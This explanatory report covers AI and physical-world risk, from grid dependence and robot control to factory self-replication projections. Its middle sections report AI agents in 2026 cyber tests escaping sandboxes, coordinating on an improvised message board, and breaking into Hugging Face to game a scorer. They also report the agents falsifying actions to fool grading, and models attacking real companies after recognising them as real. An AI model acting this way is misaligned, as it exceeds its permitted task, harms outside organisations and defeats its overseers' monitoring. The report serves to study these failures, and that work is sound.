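The blackout of 14 August 2003 involved no attack, but it cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. According to the US–Canadian task force that investigated it, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and disconnected. Alarm software in the local power company's control room had failed, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise how serious the situation had become. The final collapse then spread across the region in about seven minutes.

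The task force estimated that deliberately cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the collapse, which eventually cut off 61,800 MW, about 40 times as much. An AI system that recognised the danger and had permission to cut the demand might prevent such a collapse, but with the same permission it could also black out Cleveland by mistake.

Water systems usually fail more slowly than power grids. A full storage tank can supply a town for hours after the pumps stop, which gives staff time to find the fault and start a pump by hand. They have less time when the power is also out, because treatment works and electric pumps need the grid. A long blackout can outlast both the stored water and the fuel for backup generators.

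### When nobody can run the service without it

Switching to manual control when automation fails requires enough people to do the work. If an attack opened breakers at 60 substations and a crew needed 90 minutes to reach and restore each one, a company with 20 crews would finish in four and a half hours. If it had cut down to five crews because the automation worked well, it would need 18 hours. The crews would also need practice. CISA guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommends training them to check its output by other means, including their own senses. After the July attacks, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency urged water companies to stay able to operate by hand, Turan reports.

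Dependence can weaken an off switch without anyone removing it. Suppose that an operator suspects a fault in an AI controller. Switching it off costs *C*, and leaving a faulty one on would cost *L*. If *p* is the probability that it is faulty, switching it off is cheaper on average when:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If a fault in an automated control system could cause $1 million in damage and switching the system off costs $10,000, switching it off is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 1%. If staff have forgotten how to run the plant without the system, and switching it off therefore costs $500,000, it is worthwhile only once the chance exceeds 50%, when it may be too late to prevent the damage.

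Besides the problem of skills, companies also redesign the service around the controller. In the three-line example, a system that could reliably cut 40 MW of demand within seconds would let the company carry 240 MW instead of 200 MW over the same lines. That 20% increase would give the company a strong reason to rely on the system. But before switching it off, someone would then have to disconnect customers using 40 MW or accept that losing one line could black out the city.

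Power companies have relied on automatic relays for generations, because nobody can open a breaker by hand quickly enough to protect a transformer from a short circuit. A learned AI system is harder to test and replace than a relay. Engineers can take one relay out of service, apply a known current and see whether it trips. But a learned system that uses thousands of readings has far more possible responses than they could test, and its behaviour may drift.

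Google's cooling system had a much easier fallback, because conventional rules could take over without anyone adjusting the equipment by hand. Keeping such a fallback working can be cheap. A data centre that ran on the old rules for one day in every 30 would lose about 3% of the energy savings from AI and would learn each month whether those rules still worked. A power company would also have to pay for spare capacity and trained crews, even in years when the AI worked perfectly. After ten such years, cutting that spending would look like an obvious way to save money.

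## AI agents that entered outside computer systems in 2026

MCAS, the robotaxis and Google's cooling system could move machinery because an operator had connected them to it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that controlled no machinery broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could attack software. Later that month, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic found that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. In both cases the agents could plan, write code and use a network, and nobody had told them to attack these organisations.

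### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve secret data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, according to its technical report on the incident. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal store that they all shared.

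Some of the tasks are probably impossible. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents stuck on impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents in the package store and began leaving notes there, although OpenAI had not meant them to communicate. The best account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI to read them. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message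 board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 700 agents were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. But among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined because it might help the group cheat on the test.

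OpenAI describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found a different motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. However, they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

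The attack took one weekend. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, and that in under 13 hours they went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also altered one private repository, but the change never reached a released product.

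### How the attack ended

Activity peaked on 11 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. One agent then posted on the message board that its login no longer worked, while others waited for the service to recover.

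Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose they were. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the intrusion to agents inside its own research network, a day after it received an alert about them. The agents had also gained administrator access to that network.

OpenAI's safeguards therefore did not end the attack, and its staff had missed chances to prevent it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the company failed to act on several warning signs. According to the technical report, agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and some had reached the internet that month. On 27 June staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but decided they did not need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed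 the package store. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the weaknesses it had found and brought the store back early on 6 July. Within 47 hours, agents had reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered real outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, so the Claude models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did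 not have to break out of isolation to reach the internet.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 entered a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. It ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and credentials taken from it let the model further into that company's infrastructure.
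- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but a company that tests on this scale should still expect several such runs. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Only the newest model stopped on its own. This may be a sign of improvement, though Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

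Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the research model, which stopped once it understood the situation, but harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real.

### What the incidents cost

Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the agents reached only five customer datasets at Hugging Face, all apparently related to the tests, and some operational records of searches. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site. This limited the damage, because other developers download and run those models.

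OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports a temporary halt in AI training at Anthropic, which was not among the consequences the company listed in July. The source is an entry in a public incident monitor, and its summary is machine-written.

| Cost | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposed | Five customer datasets, four private code repositories, internal data and credentials | Several hundred database rows at one company, and credentials |
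| Outside systems affected | 41 servers and several groups of machines at Hugging Face; a test application and a user account on two other services | Systems at three organisations; 15 systems ran the malicious package |
| Repair work | Hugging Face rebuilt servers and replaced credentials; OpenAI began rebuilding a research cluster, its database and its storage | Anthropic began helping two organisations with repairs and kept trying to reach the third |
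| Pauses | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped training and running the research model and its derivatives on 25 July | Anthropic stopped all cyber tests on 23 July and later halted training temporarily |
| Physical damage | None reported | None reported |

The companies' accounts do not give the financial cost of the repair work or the staff hours it took. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI supplied free, to analyse the records. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected the attack data, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines.

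It is also unclear who should pay. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but the case will probably still raise questions of liability, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Two explanations for the lack of physical harm

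Hundreds of agents joined the attack and some gained administrator-level access to parts of the company, but as far as the reports show, nobody was hurt. One explanation is that the agents controlled no machinery. MCAS followed only a single rule, yet it played a central part in 346 deaths. A company can rebuild a server or replace a password, whereas a plane crash cannot be undone. Copied data is the main exception. Agents passed some private material through public pages on Hugging Face, and deleting those pages does not delete any copies that someone may have made. On this reading, physical control was a separate barrier that the agents' skill did not overcome.

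The other explanation is that the agents never tried to cross it. They were pursuing only a test score, and stopping a pump would not have raised it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do. One of the main coordinators on the message board assigned others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's network and the programs in the test. They found none, and Wijk and colleagues report that the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack. The agents may therefore have been able to reach much more than they did.

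A simple formula shows why the incidents cannot settle the matter:

chance of physical harm = chance of reaching equipment × chance of a harmful command once there

The chance of harm is zero if the agents had an even chance of reaching equipment but would never have used it, and also if they had no chance of reaching it but would have used it half the time. The absence of harm is consistent with both cases. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that full investigations cover this question, and acknowledges that they could take weeks or months.

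Other evidence suggests that neither chance was zero. In the tests on industrial controls described in the previous section, models operated equipment when people asked them to. The agents also caused damage that served none of their goals. Their traffic took down OpenAI's package store, and the package that Mythos 5 uploaded harmed a security company that the model did not know existed at the time. If a network also runs pumps or breakers, an accident of this kind could stop them. The lack of machinery helps explain why these incidents did little damage, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much damage the next one will do.

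### What a list of granted tools leaves out

OpenAI gave its agents little access, but they obtained much more. Many of the agents were meant to have a computer inside the sandbox and permission to fetch packages. By 13 July they had also used the open internet, a stranger's account on a storage service, a test application someone else was running in the cloud, and Hugging Face's credentials. Each step gave them the means to take another, so a list of the tools OpenAI had provided would have omitted nearly all the access that mattered.

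Anthropic made a simpler mistake when it listed the models as having no internet access. Testing the connection before the run would have revealed the error, whereas OpenAI would have had to find flaws in the package store that the store's developer did not know about.

A list made for one agent is even less informative when many agents share what they find. Suppose getting from a sandbox to a company's servers takes three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one.

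- A single agent makes all three with a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion.
- If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any one of them makes all three is about one in 830,000.
- If the 1,200 share their discoveries, the chance that the group has all three is (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰)³, or about 34%.

The true gain would be smaller than calculated, because the calculation treats the agents as independent. The real agents were mostly copies of one model and probably overlooked many of the same things. The pattern still appears in the records, where one agent found exposed Hugging Face logins and posted them on the board, and others then used them.

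Access can also outlast the agents that obtained it. The original agents had been removed, but OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents running on a different model found keys the original agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package store.

An operator could monitor what agents do instead of relying on the permissions it has granted, but the records may not be accurate. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they noticed were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. More thorough falsification would have been harder to detect.

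Even capable agents could not get into everything. One GPT-5.6 agent that had taken over a Hugging Face server tried to read a wider set of secrets but was denied access. The agents' behaviour also depended on their set-up. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in a released product could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than 99%. OpenAI ran these experiments on its own models, so an independent check would be useful.

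OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run behind two separate network barriers, so that a flaw in one is not enough to let them out. Engineers keep a plant's safety system separate from its ordinary controls for a similar reason. A water company could apply similar reasoning before giving an agent access only to office email. It would list the accounts someone could open from that mailbox, for instance by resetting a password, then whatever those accounts give access to, and continue until it found nothing new or reached the controls of a pump.

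## Robots directed by language models

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no machinery to control. Researchers have connected similar models to robot arms and to wheeled and four-legged robots, so there is now direct evidence of what a capable model can do when it controls a robot.

### From a camera image to a motor command

Suppose someone asks a two-armed robot to stack some bowls. In the set-up that Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, a general-purpose language model controls the arms as follows:

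1. **Perception.** The model receives the instruction, images from three cameras and readings of the arms' positions.
2. **Plan.** It works out the next step. The bowls are too wide for the gripper, for instance, so it has to pinch one by the side.
3. **Target.** It writes seven numbers for each arm: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far to open the gripper.
4. **Conversion.** Ordinary software calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there.
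5. **Guards.** Fixed rules check those angles before anything moves. One rule trims commands that exceed the arms' limits, and another caps the distance of a single movement. A guard can also reject a command outright.
6. **Movement.** The motors turn, the cameras take new images and the loop repeats, up to 40 times.

In direct control, the language model chooses every movement. Robotics companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind instead have a language model make the plan and a vision-language-action model (VLA) carry it out. A VLA is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. According to *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026), one early VLA design cut movements into small steps and predicted them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Newer designs add a smaller network that specialises in producing motion.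 In a third approach, the language model writes a program that runs the robot. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that people or other models can store, inspect and correct such a program.

Speed is one reason to split control of a robot between a language model and a low-level controller. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance, while a language model that answers without extended reasoning produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, according to Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) in *Claude plays robotics*. An object dropped from one metre lands in less than half a second, so a robot that depended on the language model for balance would fall before the next command arrived. The low-level controller therefore has to keep the robot upright while the model decides where to go.

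Guards and low-level controllers can refuse only the commands that their rules cover. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which software rejected invalid targets, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still commanded unsafe movements on real robot arms and damaged equipment. The team stopped after 33 recorded trials.

The models' own refusals add little protection. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), Leet, Menon and colleagues gave six models four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll. The other three instructions included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and no model refused any of them more than once in 20 attempts. A cap on the length of each movement would not prevent this, because a robot can put a can on a burner in a series of short movements.

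### Butter-Bench and Project Fetch

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces, designed *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) to isolate the planning part of controlling a robot. The benchmark put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot so simple that it needed no vision-language-action model (VLA). The models could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map and send messages. The six tasks involved delivering butter and included finding a package, identifying which bag held the butter and waiting until the recipient had taken it. Each of six models tried each task five times.

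Three people who steered the same robot through a web page completed 95% of the tasks on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. No model detected that the recipient had moved away from the place marked on the map. In the waiting task, models succeeded 10% of the time and people 67%. One model sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery.

Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which had extra training for robotics, succeeded in 8 of 30 runs (27%), compared with 12 of 30 for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the models and the people is far too large to be explained that way.

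The robot also fell down stairs. Some falls happened because the model had not been told that the robot had wheels. Once the researchers told it, it began avoiding stairs. In another case, the model tried to warn people about the stairs and drove the robot closer to photograph them, but it controlled the wheels too poorly to keep the robot from going over the edge.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a model helps people program a robot. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Both teams had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own software and finally without human steering.

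The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the four programming tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude rejected the easiest way to connect because of misleading information online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

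In a near miss the same day, the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot's own controls did nothing to stop it, and the organiser caught it and switched it off. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a human arithmetic error.

Because the experiment had two teams and lasted one day, it gives only a rough idea of the benefit. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

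Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked alone except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. The model finished the same four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds, about 19 times as fast as the human team with Claude. It still could not fetch the ball, a task that depends on touch and timing and on which there had been little progress. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but could not correct the ball's path when it rolled off course.

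### Does a more capable model control a body better?

Zhang and colleagues let language models directly control simulated robot arms on 42 tasks and compared the results with the published scores of 40 specialised robot models. The table gives success rates for two OpenAI models and for DM0.5, the best of the specialised models.

| Type of task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 0% | 30.5% | 11.0% |
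| Precision | 0% | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences | 0% | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 1.7% | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended | 2.8% | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| **Average** | **0.9%** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** |

Both OpenAI models used the same robot and software, so most of the jump from 0.9% to 22.5% comes from the newer model itself. Its lead over the specialists is less certain, because the language models received written descriptions of each task that the specialists did not, and GPT-6 Astra beat DM0.5 on only two of the five task types. It arranged number tiles and solved equations well, but never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which the best specialist did 59% of the time.

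Tests on real robot arms show the same progress. Leet and colleagues gave nine models six tasks, with 20 attempts at each, and gave partial credit. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 48.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same. In the bowl-stacking task, five of the newer models succeeded in at least 70% of attempts, while the other four succeeded in at most 25%. The weaker models often could not tell whether they were holding a bowl, whereas the stronger ones checked by trying to lift it.

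The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That trend cannot last long, because a score of 48.4% can double only once more. An instance of GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, also graded the attempts. The large differences between older and newer models are probably real, but the ranking of the top models is less certain.

Models with better scores were not always more practical for controlling robots. Argon took about 8.5 minutes per step, and while the arms waited for its output, they sometimes hung in strained positions until one overheated and ended the attempt. GPT-6 Astra, on its fastest setting, took 1.1 minutes per step and cost $4.51 per step.

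Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, looked at where GPT-6 Astra goes wrong. They had it state the purpose of each movement, and a second copy of the model judged whether the movement achieved it. That judge agreed with human reviewers on 79% of outcomes at first, and on more than 90% after the reviewers looked again at the disagreements. Across 12 sets of tasks:

- Movements that contradicted the model's stated choice of object, category or order made up only 0.2% of failures.
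- Half of the successful attempts included at least one failed movement that the model later put right.
- Most failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too high or too far to one side.
- The model recovered from only about a third of its alignment errors, such as a plug that did not quite meet its socket.

Better reasoning seems to help a robot choose what to do and recover from mistakes, but it helps much less with the last few millimetres of a precise movement. The equipment may be part of the reason, since a model that relies on cameras gets no touch signal when a plug hits the edge of a socket.

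What a robot can do also depends on the software between it and the model. Berman and colleagues found that models controlling a simulated arm directly completed at most 5.5% of tasks, and did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA). The pair usually did worse than the VLA alone, though the strongest models helped on tasks that the VLA could not do. Li and colleagues cite a system that raised its success rate from 14% to 62% on one set of tasks by recording each step, re-running repaired programs and keeping a library of earlier solutions. A regulator who knew only which model a robot used would therefore have a poor idea of what the robot could do.

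Size alone does not reliably predict how well a model controls a robot. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) contain a general vision-language model, often a small one. *VLM4VLA* (2026) and *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) each compared several of these general models and got inconsistent results. In *GigaBrain-0.7*, a larger one did not always make a better robot. One widely used system has 2 billion parameters. *ScaleVLA* (2026) shows that a model with 552 billion can also control a robot with delays of under a second, but it needs more expensive hardware.

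Models still perform poorly on harder tests. *RoboColosseum* (2026) tested robots on varied open-world tasks and found low success rates for both general and specialised models, although the general models matched or outperformed the specialised ones in some comparisons. Three leading models failed every task in the main test of *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), which simulates realistic physical work. On easier tasks, they succeeded 18% to 35% of the time with fixed arms and at most 20% of the time when the robot also had to move around.

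### Injuries, lawsuits and shared security flaws

Factory robots were killing people long before anyone connected them to language models. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. Most of the robots were stationary. As with MCAS, the danger came from a strong actuator and a person within its reach. The count excludes nonfatal injuries and isn't adjusted for the number of robots in use, so it cannot show whether robots are more dangerous than the machines they replaced.

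In 2025 Peter Hinterdobler, a former Tesla technician, sued Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc for $51 million, alleging that an industrial robot arm had struck him and knocked him unconscious.

The evidence on humanoid robots' safety consists mostly of videos and claims. A 2025 video shows a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree thrashing its limbs while hanging from a stand near people. Its owner said a whole-body control program had been running while the robot's feet were off the ground. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure, alleged in a lawsuit that the company had fired him for warning that its humanoids were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance.

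A security flaw can affect every robot of the same model. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including two humanoids and the Go2, the type of robot dog used in Project Fetch. It let someone nearby take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes. The flaw could have led to a common-cause failure like those in the robotaxi fleets, although Bluetooth's short range would have slowed the spread of an infection between buildings. Researchers have also manipulated robots run by language models into harmful actions that the models were supposed to refuse.

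### RAND's warning

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what such flaws could mean if millions of capable robots were in use. They warn that these robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile state, a criminal group or an AI system that had escaped human control. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Such a system might find a flaw common to many robots and then direct all of them at once.

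The main example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the area's fuel tanks, while other vehicles block the roads and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. Recovery might be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people who knew how to make repairs.

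The paper arranges its remedies in a pyramid. The base is safe design, so that a malfunctioning robot goes to a place where it can wait without endangering anyone. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer consists of laws, liability and, for the most dangerous uses, bans.

Vermeer and colleagues also advise makers to favour specialised machines and leave out features the job does not require. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. They worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run AGI. They suggest governments might ban such robots in some sensitive places or regulate them carefully. Their other options include keeping AGI out of robot controllers, limiting speed and grip strength, and installing software updates only by cable at authorised charging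 stations.

Limits on hardware seem to be the strongest part of this advice. Developers now connect one general model to many kinds of robot, so a machine sold for a single task can gain new behaviour without new hardware. A hostile update could remove a speed limit set in software, but it could not add an arm or a stronger motor.

According to RAND's paper, the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and companies could reduce those risks by properly applying existing security practices. The paper also identifies few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of capabilities without an economic cost. The mobility and dexterity that would let a robot carry explosives would also let it lift a patient or clear rubble. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since some makers would ignore it and others would design around its wording.

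### What hijacked robots could do today

RAND's figure of millions of robots combines market data on mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, few of which have hands. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, but most of those stay in one place. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Robots with both legs and hands, the combination RAND fears, were therefore still rare, and none of them had AGI on board. In the tests on real arms described above, the language models ran on remote computers, so cutting the connection would have stopped them, but that would not stop a smaller model running on the robot itself.

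The number of robots one flaw could affect depends on how similar their software is. If a million robots were divided equally among 20 makers with unrelated software, a flaw in one maker's system would expose 50,000 of them. If one maker made 40% of the robots, a flaw in its system would expose 400,000. Different makers' robots could also share a weakness if they relied on the same language model or update service, even if their bodies were completely different.

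Physical limits reduce the threat further. Unitree's G1 humanoid weighs about 35 kilograms, runs for about two hours on a battery and can carry two or three kilograms in each arm. Walking at one metre a second, it could cover at most about seven kilometres on one charge. These limits matter less in the port scenario, where vehicles and drones could do most of the carrying. But that scenario also requires a large supply of explosives, which can't be supplied through software, and a person or machine to load them. Language models may not be able to direct the loading, since those in the tests above often failed to pick up an object on a table.

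The blocked roads are much easier to believe, because robotaxis in Wuhan and San Francisco have already blocked roads by accident. Cars can also travel far on one charge, and blocking a road does not require hands.

Robots also break down. If 5% of the working robots in a hijacked fleet failed each day and nobody repaired them, about half the fleet would still be working after two weeks (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). To keep control of a city with robots, an AI system would need people or other robots to charge and repair them, though it would not need this help for an attack planned to last one afternoon.

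## Factories that could build more factories

A robot fleet wears out without repairs. Factories that could make new robots, along with the machines and power plants for further factories, would remove that limit. Whoever ran them would control far more resources than in any of the earlier cases. No such factories exist, so the evidence is limited to projections and data on today's industry.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

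Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It assumes that AI can already do most mental work and divides what follows into three stages. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough and ask readers not to put too much confidence in its methods.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might carry phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI system could watch the work, advise each person in real time and coordinate thousands of people on one project. The note multiplies three gains:

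2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The first figure reflects studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones. The second compares top firms with average firms. The third assumes that office workers displaced by AI take up manual work. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that output could rise tenfold this way within a few years.

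That estimate is probably too high. Top firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the figures counts some of the gain twice. The estimate also leaves out equipment. Mills with spare capacity could raise output at once, but making ten times as much steel would require many more furnaces, however well the AI system directed the workers.

Even a much smaller gain would matter for risk, because this stage needs no robots. An AI system that could pay or persuade people could use skilled workers immediately. But workers, unlike machines, can go on strike, ask what the parts are for or call the police.

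In the second stage, robots take over the physical work. Many factories would make parts for one another's machines, and together they could reproduce the whole network, though no single robot would copy itself. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's equipment.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could build more factories is to compare the value they add with the value of their equipment and buildings. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so it would take about two years to add as much value as they are worth. (Forethought's note prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) Forethought thinks that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing workers, and that good AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four.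 Its final estimate is a year or less.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is for a robot built in an existing factory, and building new factories quickly is expensive, so the estimate rises to between one and two years. Including the savings on wages for human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

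Both results depend on guesses about how much AI would improve production. The note also gives inconsistent estimates of the time to the first doubling, with about a year in its main text and "a few years" in its appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on cost trends in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit into six years. That is impossible, so some physical limit would have to end the acceleration.

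Nanotechnology, the third stage, is the note's guess at where that limit lies. Very small machines could take in energy and materials faster for their weight, much as bacteria multiply faster than large animals. The machines would still have to be complex enough to build everything else, so the estimate is based on fast-breeding animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests that machines might double in days or weeks. This is much the weakest of the three estimates. Animals show that complex things can copy themselves this quickly, but a rat lives on food that other organisms have made, and it produces only more rats, while the machines would have to build many other things.

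### How a table of purchases gives a growth rate

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a more careful estimate of the second stage using input-output tables for the whole US economy, in which the government records what each industry buys from every other. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity, and machine makers buy steel, electronics and plastics. Companion tables record how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

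Industry today cannot manufacture workers, so a company that doubled its machines would have nobody to run half of them. This is one reason people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots and computers did all the work, industry could make its own workforce, and growth would depend on how fast equipment could produce more equipment.

Suppose that an automated economy has 100 identical machines and only two industries, steelworks and machine shops.

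- A machine in a steelworks makes 22 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in a machine shop builds two new machines a year, each from 9 tonnes of steel.
- One machine in ten wears out each year.

If all 100 machines were in machine shops, they would have no steel to work with. Growth is fastest with 45 in steelworks and 55 in machine shops. The steelworks then make 45 × 22 = 990 tonnes, exactly enough for the shops to build 55 × 2 = 110 machines. Ten old machines wear out, which leaves 200. The next year, 90 machines make steel, 110 build machines and the total reaches 400. In general:

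share in machine shops = *s* ÷ (*s* + *m* × *t*)

yearly growth = *m* × share in machine shops − share that wears out

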